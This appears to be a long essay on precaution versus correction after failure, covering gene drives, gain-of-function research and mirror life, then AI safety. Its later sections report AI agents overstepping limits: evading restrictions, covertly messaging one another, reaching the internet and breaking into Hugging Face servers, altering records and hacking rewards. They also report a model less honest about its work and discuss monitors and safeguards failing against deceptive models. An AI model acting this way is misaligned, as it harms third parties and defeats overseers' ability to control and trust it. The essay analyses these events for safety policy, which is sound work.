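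Critics sometimes foresaw which species would suffer but were wrong about the cause. In 1999 John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University reported that monarch butterfly caterpillars died more often on leaves dusted with pollen from maize that makes its own insecticide. Larger studies in 2001 found that caterpillars in the fields were rarely exposed to enough pollen to harm them. But farmers were also planting crops that tolerate weedkiller, and the weedkiller destroyed milkweed, the only plant the caterpillars eat. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated in 2013 that milkweed in the American Midwest had declined by 58% between 1999 and 2010. Researchers disagree about how much this loss has reduced monarch numbers.

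### What did delaying golden rice cost?

Golden rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay in approving the rice.

Their estimate assumes that the rice was ready in the early 2000s, which is doubtful, and that regulation and opposition kept it from people who would have eaten it. The original rice of 2000 contained little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. In 2014 the institute developing it in the Philippines reported that its leading version yielded less than local rice. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover concluded in 2016 that such breeding problems explained much of the delay. The benefit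 would also have depended on how much of the rice people ate. Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated in 2006 that it could prevent about 9% to 59% of the harm from vitamin A deficiency in India, depending on this and other assumptions.

The harm caused by caution is easier to see after 2021, when regulators in the Philippines approved Golden Rice for farming. Farmers had begun to grow it when a court revoked the permit in 2024, citing a lack of scientific certainty about its safety. Breeding problems can't explain that delay, because the rice had already been developed and approved. How much harm the delay does depends on how many children in the affected areas get vitamin A from capsules or other food.

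### The warning about gene drives

A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive raises that share to nearly all, so even a gene that harms its carriers can spread through a wild population. In July 2014 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist then at Harvard, and his colleagues pointed out that a new gene-editing tool could make such drives practical in many species. They published the idea before anyone had used the tool to build one, so that the public and regulators could discuss it first.

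Simple arithmetic shows why they were worried. Suppose 1% of the mosquitoes in an area carry a drive that always passes to offspring and does no harm to its carriers. If they mate at random, a young mosquito lacks the drive only when both its parents lack it. The share without the drive therefore squares itself in each generation, and after *n* generations it is

*0.99^(2ⁿ)*

About 28% of the mosquitoes carry the drive after five generations, 72% after seven and more than 99% after nine. An ordinary gene that made no difference to survival would still be in about 1%. Real drives spread less reliably, because they can fail to copy themselves and some insects develop resistance.

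Many biologists expected that resistance would keep an accidental release from spreading far. In 2018 Charleston Noble, Esvelt and colleagues published models in which the drive usually spread far before resistance could stop it. A few escaped animals could start an invasion, and migrants could carry the drive to neighbouring populations. Esvelt had already said publicly that he had been wrong to suggest standard drives for conservation.

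He and others turned to designs that limit themselves. In a "daisy chain", one genetic element helps a second to spread, and the second helps a third, but nothing helps the first. Ordinary inheritance dilutes the first element, and then the others stop spreading. A team could try such a drive in one area without committing a whole continent to it. But the team would need to release more insects, perhaps in many rounds, which is expensive for a disease as widespread as malaria.

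### Will anyone release the mosquitoes?

Target Malaria, a research group trying to suppress malaria mosquitoes, still uses a self-sustaining gene drive. NewsGhana's *Inside the science* describes how the group tests the drive in small cages, then in larger indoor spaces that imitate natural conditions. In one test, the drive controlled mosquitoes in large cages for a year. In results published in December 2025, another version eliminated caged populations by producing mostly males, according to NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations*.

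Nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild by late 2026. Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. It is first studying modified mosquitoes without a drive in Uganda. Burkina Faso suspended the group's work in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. A separate project in Tanzania presented a drive in June 2026 that would stop mosquitoes from transmitting malaria instead of killing them off, according to The Citizen's *Tanzania scientists develop gene-drive mosquito technology in major malaria breakthrough* (2026).

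Cage tests can show whether a gene drive works in mosquitoes, but not how releasing it would affect the animals that eat them or people in neighboring countries. Target Malaria's researchers say environmental studies suggest that other species would take the mosquitoes' place. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a group that monitors biotechnology in Burkina Faso, expects unpredictable effects and wants a moratorium. Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix* notes that nobody can take back the altered genes once they are released.

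Delay is harmful too. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024. If a gene drive could prevent a tenth of those deaths, about 61,000 more people would die for each year it was delayed. A year of ecological field studies is therefore easy to defend only if the results could be serious enough to change the plan. A drive released in one country could spread to the next, so it also matters who decides. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants African countries to own the data and make the final decision. He has also asked who would be liable for harm and whether anyone could stop a release.

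### Research that could make pathogens more dangerous

Some experiments, which researchers usually call gain-of-function research, may make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters hope this research will help them recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines, while critics fear that a laboratory accident will start a pandemic. The dispute became public in 2011, when two teams announced that they had made bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets.

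In 2014 several accidents at American government laboratories came to light, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. That October the government stopped funding some experiments on flu and the coronaviruses SARS and MERS. The evidence about the risk was poor. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Tom Inglesby estimated that a year of such flu research in one laboratory had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies, calculated that such an event should happen less than once in 33 billion years.

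A few years without an accident can't settle this disagreement. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) cites Imperiale's guess that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the most worrying work. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a pandemic, the chance of ten years without one would still be about 89% (0.999¹²⁰). It would be 99% if the risk were one in 10,000, and nearly 100% if Fouchier was right. Scientists also disagree about whether the covid pandemic began in a laboratory, so even a disaster may not clearly show how risky the work is.

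### Rules that keep changing

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added a review of the potential dangers and benefits. Francis Collins, then its director, said the research helped scientists prepare for fast-changing pathogens, according to The Verge Today (2017). In May 2024 the government published clearer rules to take effect a year later. Lipsitch gave them an A minus, though Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that he was disappointed by how little the public would learn about risky projects.

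In May 2025, as those rules were about to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and write a stricter policy. NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* report. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so few experts expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants. Some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

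The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published in July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, if the result could seriously harm society. A new independent body must review projects where such an outcome is possible but less likely. The earlier rules relied partly on lists of pathogens, but the new policy can apply to any pathogen. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance. Privately funded work remains mostly outside the ban, though institutions that receive federal money must report it.

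The policy also requires researchers to keep checking whether their work could become dangerous, and to stop and report it within 24 hours if it does. Anyone who fails to recognise and report an unexpected danger may lose federal funding for up to five years. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall objects that researchers run experiments because they can't always predict the results. Requiring them to report unexpected dangers is sensible, but punishing them for failing to recognise one may lead them to avoid useful experiments.

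Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology warned that stopping some of this work would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks (ASM, 2026). One of its officers told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Such investment would reduce the chance of an accident but not the danger that somebody misuses the published results.

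### A warning about life that does not exist

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but some laboratories had hoped to. Chemists already make mirror versions of individual molecules.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium without strong evidence that it would be safe. They also published a 299-page technical report. Several of them had once regarded creating mirror organisms as a long-term goal, but their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They argued that immune systems would have trouble recognising the bacteria and that natural predators could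 not easily attack them, so an escaped strain might infect people, animals and plants and spread across the world.

This reasoning relies on experiments with mirror molecules and on well-known biology, but nobody has observed a whole mirror organism. It might starve, because it could not digest many ordinary nutrients, though the scientists who issued the warning had considered this and thought a sufficiently robust strain could survive. British scientific advisers noted that a mirror bacterium's structure might also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells, according to KZ24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Other scientists think a ban is premature, and some worry that it would spread to useful research, such as work on mirror molecules, which break down slowly in the body and could make good drugs.

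Researchers can test part of the argument without making a mirror bacterium, for example by checking how immune cells respond to mirror proteins, but they can't test all of it this way because a live bacterium multiplies and evolves. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of a 2026 report by the research organisation RAND, argues that the first successful experiment might also be the point when containment becomes impossible, and so rejects waiting for early signs of harm. That argument may be too pessimistic about a fragile first strain in a sealed laboratory, but such a strain would still show others that mirror life is possible.

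Researchers lose little by avoiding mirror bacteria at the moment, because chemists can make mirror molecules without them. Suppose that avoiding the bacteria means forgoing a billion dollars in savings on drugs, and that a catastrophe would kill 100 million people. If a government values each life at a million dollars, avoiding the bacteria is worthwhile as long as it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 100,000 (10⁹ / 10¹⁴). The case for banning mirror molecules as well is much weaker, because that would mean giving up the drugs themselves.

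Governments have done little so far. A US policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but by that September no country had passed a law against creating them. Scientists and officials discussed possible rules at a conference in Singapore later that month. There may still be time, as *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that such organisms might be possible in ten to 30 years.

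### Why some warnings were easier to settle

| Technique | Could people undo a harmful release? | Who would have to cooperate? | Could researchers test it on a small scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Perhaps not, but weakened bacteria tended to die out | A small number of laboratories in 1974 | Yes, in closed laboratories |
| Modified crops | Usually, though stray seeds can persist | Seed companies and millions of farmers | Yes, in field trials |
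| Self-sustaining gene drives | Probably not | A few laboratories and all the countries the drive could reach | In cages, but an outdoor trial might spread |
| More dangerous pathogens | Not after a pandemic starts | Perhaps a dozen laboratories, and possibly more in future | Not for spread between people |
| Mirror bacteria | Probably not | Any laboratory that learns how to make them | Only their molecules |

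Five famous cases are too few to show how often biologists' warnings are right, but they suggest why some disputes ended sooner than others. Biologists could test the main fear about recombinant DNA, so they had a reason to relax the rules when the results were reassuring. Nobody can safely test whether an altered flu virus would cause a pandemic, so no experiment could settle the dispute between Lipsitch and Fouchier, and American rules have changed with each new administration's view of the risk.

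The number of laboratories matters most where a mistake is irreversible. If each laboratory has a 95% chance of keeping to an agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep to it is about 60% for ten laboratories and less than 1% for a hundred. A breach of the 1974 pause would probably have done no harm, since the experiments turned out to be much safer than people feared, but a single breach of a ban on mirror bacteria could defeat the ban's purpose. That is a reason to agree on a ban while few people know how to make the bacteria, even though the evidence of danger is still incomplete.

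Biologists have sometimes been able to make a mistake less permanent. Curtiss did this with bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory, and Esvelt is trying to do it with gene drives that eventually stop spreading. Both had to foresee that an escape was possible, but not how it would happen. This approach is less reliable for mirror bacteria. A careful team could make a strain that depends on a nutrient only the laboratory supplies, but another team that had learned the method could omit that safeguard.

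## Can AI be made safe by correcting it after it fails?

Trial and error seems better suited to a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers than to an escaped bacterium, because the company can replace the chatbot overnight. But a company can't withdraw a model once other people have downloaded copies, and some writers expect future AI systems to resist correction. People who disagree about how much developers should prove in advance often have different systems and failures in mind.

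### Learning from each release

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months in case people misused it. In 2025 the company explained that it had expected very capable AI to arrive in a single leap, and so had thought the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. It now expects a long series of gradually stronger systems, and thinks people learn how to make the next one safe by using the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

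OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) defends the approach with the example of a model that could work on hard problems for long periods without help. The usual tests had not shown that it would keep looking for ways around its restrictions where earlier models gave up. In one case, staff had told it to report a result only on the company's messaging service, but the task's instructions said to post results publicly. The model spent an hour finding a gap in its restrictions and then posted the result publicly.

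OpenAI paused the model, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed a few of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones minor. It then let some employees use the model again. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should start with few users, watch closely and keep the ability to stop.

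Even in this case, OpenAI could not fully undo the leak. It quickly closed the public post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The leak did no harm because it revealed only a better way to train a small language model.

Correcting AI after it fails also depends on people continuing to monitor it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects competition to end this oversight, because companies will stop asking for human approval once it no longer improves the work.

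### Resilience, or no second attempt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also rely on correction but expect the rest of society to do much of it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganise them around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to notice problems. They doubt that developers can build most of the protection into the model. A model asked to draft a polite email can't distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, so better mail filters would help more.

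They regard a disaster caused by an AI with the wrong goals as speculative. They argue that an AI that badly misread its instructions would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They don't think anyone can put a meaningful probability on such a disaster, so they recommend measures that help in many possible futures, such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against hackers. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few systems, which is similar to Wildavsky's reason for defending variety.

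Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that correction after failure can work for AI much more capable than people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems without being able to choose what the systems end up pursuing. Because weak systems could not take control even if they tried, practice on them may not prepare people for what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try, when a failure would leave no chance for a second attempt.

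Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that hopeful stories about AI don't cancel out the frightening ones, because a future in which superhuman AI treats people well is a very specific outcome. They compare it to a future in which exactly eight whales remain in 200 years, all of them purple. Someone could write hundreds of stories with that ending, and it would still be unlikely. The comparison is fair only if training gives developers very little influence over an AI's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this is true of current methods, and much of their disagreement with optimists is over this point. They think people could learn to build superhuman AI safely with a lot more time, so they want the world to stop developing it for now.

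Governments have to act before anyone settles this dispute. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls their problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose useless rules that are hard to remove, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but AI makes it harder because, according to the same report, models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so good test results before release are weaker evidence than they used to be.

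### A flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas and encouraging their anger or doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished about a day later.

The fault was foreseeable, because researchers had published work on flattery by chatbots in 2023 and OpenAI's own staff had discussed the risk. The company later explained that it had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which probably weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. It did not test specifically for flattery before release. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but its scores were good and users in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, a decision the company has since called wrong.

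OpenAI could correct the fault quickly because users could see it and the company controlled the computers that ran the model. Withdrawing the update would not have restored the job of anyone who had quit on the chatbot's advice, but most users probably lost little. Subtler flattery might have lasted much longer, because OpenAI judged whether users were happy partly by the same ratings that had helped cause the fault.

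### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is a harder test for correction. In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training research models whose agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access in many of the training tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. In July OpenAI gave them ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents that were stuck on a task pooled their discoveries, and some broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's request. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents had used the agents'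 message board and about 700 of those had joined the attack.

Most of the agents had already produced the answers they needed without solving the tasks, but they had read that the scoring program would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that program. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check their method, so the attack could not have raised their scores. An engineer who had considered what the agents could gain from attacking another company would have correctly concluded that they could gain nothing, and might have stopped worrying. To predict the attack, she would have had to know what the agents would mistakenly believe about the test.

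People had predicted most of the factors behind the attack. Researchers had known about reward hacking for a decade, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) had listed collusion between AI systems as one of seven conditions in which alignment techniques might fail. ExploitGym's designers suspected that a few of its tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have foreseen what would happen when very persistent agents met impossible tasks and could talk to one another. In this respect the attack resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents, except that the agents were searching for weak points.

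Training may have made this worse by teaching agents to get round their restrictions while engineers were learning from the agents' failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training after getting round restrictions.

### Ten weeks of warnings

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after missing several chances to notice sooner. It published its defence of iterative deployment the same day.

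| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before OpenAI traced the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 69 |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | About 55 |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and the staff on call let the test continue | 23 |
| 5 July | Security staff begin to repair the service that the agents had misused | 15 |
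| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | 4 |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate | 1 |

The repair that began on 5 July failed to correct the agents' behaviour. Security staff closed one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. But the people in charge did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of it in May, so they fixed a security problem without noticing the behaviour behind it. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new way to reach the internet. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data.

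Many of the precautions that might have stopped the attack already existed. OpenAI had programs that monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but it did not use those programs in these tests. It also ran the tests without some of the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure what the models could do. It later found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it.

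OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had improved those monitors using what it knew about the attack, so they might do worse against a different one. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and the staff who received the 27 June alert did not stop the test.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems. The companies could replace passwords and rebuild servers, but they could not recall every copy of the data, some of which agents had made public. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. A technology company could recover from this failure, but Forlini notes that an attack on a bank or a hospital could be more serious.

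Supporters of resilience can point out that Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep an unreliable AI away from important tasks, and the model mainly responsible for this attack did the damage while its makers were still testing it, when it had no customers who could reject it. The attack also fits part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since the agents got round a repair and altered records of what they had done. However, some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI shut the tests down once it understood what was happening, so the attack doesn't show that people could not have stopped the agents.

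Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios. The Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations during wrongly configured tests going back to April, so the earliest case went unreported for about three months or more. Badly configured software is one of the most predictable causes of security failures, and developers don't need special knowledge of AI to check for it before a test. These intrusions also seem to have been recoverable.

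### A feared harm that researchers could test

Researchers can sometimes get evidence about a danger without waiting for an accident. AI companies have long worried that their models could help untrained people make biological weapons, and in 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they could not rule this out. A randomised trial published in 2026 tested part of this fear. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus. Some had help from AI models, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

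Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it. Chance could easily produce such a difference, so it does not show that AI made people worse at the work. Chance could also hide a real benefit, since a rough 95% confidence interval runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, and an extra six points would almost double the success rate. The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the models had not substantially increased the number of novices who finished, though they may have helped a little.

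The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it can't show what later ones would do. It also can't show how much any model would help a trained biologist. Researchers would have to repeat it as models improve, and each trial takes months. Still, it produced evidence about a catastrophic harm before anyone had suffered it, which correction after the fact can't do.

### From pauses to safety cases

OpenAI at first responded to the Hugging Face attack by pausing some training and making repairs. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

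OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons: the attack, and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability classed as "Critical" under the company's safety rules. The second reason concerned Astra's possible abilities rather than anything it had done. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also told a journalist that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

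Despite the repairs, an agent in training used a configuration error in September to reach a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and using its most capable models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

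In the same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's explanation that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond what users had allowed. OpenAI had released the flattering update in 2025 despite its testers' doubts, but this time it cancelled the release because of internal test results.

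OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring written evidence of safety before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. A safety case for an AI test might claim that the agents can't reach the internet, list the barriers that prevent it and describe the attempts to get through each one.

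A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but in 2009 an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that it had missed the most important dangers. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for 30 years.

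OpenAI's guidelines try to prevent this. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, a second employee must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, and a discovery that undermines the safety case should lead to a pause.

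These rules would have helped with some of that summer's failures. A safety case for the July tests would have had to state that agents could not reach the internet, and the team that saw agents reach it in May would have had a clear reason to report it. The automatic stop would not have helped on 27 June, because staff did respond to that alert and decided to let the test continue.

OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The leaders with a veto also work for the company that wants the model. OpenAI treats rigorous safety cases as a distant goal because each new level of ability can bring behaviour nobody has seen before. Mowshowitz thought the full set of rules would be a great improvement but might not be enough.

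A safety case still relies on trial and error, because much of its evidence comes from smaller training runs and from attempts to break the safeguards. But the developer has to find the errors in a closed environment and deal with them before continuing, instead of waiting for another company to report a break-in.

### Who checks the proof?

OpenAI tightened its rules further in the autumn. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required models to pass a safety review before each stage, from research to public release. The company had also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

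Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified this. By late October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the problem extended well beyond Hugging Face.

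By December OpenAI wanted other companies to accept similar duties. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability. Ability would be measured partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without passing the limit. The proposal left open who would enforce the limits.

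OpenAI's main argument for common standards is that they would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. It had paused without knowing whether its rivals were taking similar precautions. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. If so, the delay was purely anticipatory. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

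### Safeguards that fail together

OpenAI now relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm. Dung and Mai point out that this helps much less if the layers fail for the same reasons, as alarms do when they share a power supply.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model deceives its developers so well that every safeguard fails, and that otherwise each safeguard fails independently 10% of the time. The chance that all of them fail is about 11% with one safeguard, 2% with two, 1.1% with three, and still about 1% with ten. After the third, another safeguard barely reduces the risk unless it also works against a deceptive model.

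Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions in which they might fail, such as early deception or a sudden jump in ability. The techniques that take the fewest resources to use, including training on human or AI feedback, shared almost all of their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complemented each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and change the internal activity linked to a trait such as honesty. Debate might expose a deceptive model that could defeat representation engineering, and representation engineering avoids the risk that the two AI systems in a debate will collude.

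Both techniques still rely on the model behaving as well in new situations as it did in training. Every other technique examined also relies on this, except a proposed AI that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. That AI would probably be less capable than competing systems for some time, so companies have little reason to build it.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on their reading of the literature, not on experiments, and it leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which they expect to have different weaknesses. That difference is the natural reply to their worry, since a secure test environment can contain even a dishonest model. But OpenAI's experience shows that quite different safeguards can also fail together. The company had not applied several of its safeguards to the July tests, so it relied almost entirely on the test environment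 for containment. Agents later read secrets that included credentials for one of the company's security monitoring tools, so a failure of containment could also have weakened the monitoring.

Developers can try to keep their safeguards independent. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI advises against showing a model's written reasoning to the programs that score the model during training. If those programs saw the reasoning, the model might learn to make it look innocent while still cheating, and monitors that read the reasoning would then miss the same cheating that training had failed to prevent.

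### Would it be better to fail early?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and much of its later caution came from it. If its monitors had prevented the attack, it might have gone on to train stronger models under weaker controls and had a worse accident later. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a general argument of this kind. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. Chalk would help her to climb higher, so it would make her fall worse. For AI, the argument runs:

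1. A safety failure will certainly happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.
5. They should therefore not add safety measures to AI.

They define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, so the Hugging Face attack does not count. They also exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. They offer the conclusion as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects it to say which premise is false.

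An optimist would reject the first premise, saying that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that each improvement is harder than the last, as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the board. Even if AI helped with safety as much as it added to the danger, the danger would still be ahead some of the time. Others hope to limit the damage instead of preventing it, to which the reply is that damage is easier to do than to undo.

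A third group thinks people would learn from the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply with an analogy that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every later climb. A simple model shows that this reply is hasty. Suppose AI passes through three levels of power, and a failure would kill 10,000 people at the first level, a million at the second and 100 million at the third.

| Chance of failure at each level | Average deaths if the first failure ends AI development | Average deaths if development continues anyway |
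|---|---|---|
| 50%, without safety measures | 12.8 million | 50.5 million |
| 30%, with weak measures | 14.9 million | 30.3 million |
| 10%, with strong measures | 8.2 million | 10.1 million |

If the first failure ends development, weak safety measures do make things worse, because they raise the chance that AI reaches the third level, but strong measures still help. If development continues after a failure, both weak and strong measures help. The argument is therefore strongest when an early disaster would persuade people to stop.

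Cappelen and colleagues could object that strong measures only postpone the failure, because there will always be a fourth level. But once a failure could kill everyone, delaying it further can hardly make it deadlier. They accept that if the damage has a limit, their argument applies only until a failure might be fatal, though they suggest that an AI could do worse things to people than kill them.

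The events of 2026 don't suggest that early failures stop people for long. OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days. An actual disaster might have had more effect, but nobody can count on that. OpenAI did learn from the attack, but it could have learned much of that from a monitor that caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The argument applies better to measures that hide a weakness without removing it, such as training a model until it passes one particular test.

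The argument also gives no reason to build AI without protections rather than not build it at all. Anyone certain that the climber will fall should ask her to come down. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as a possible response.
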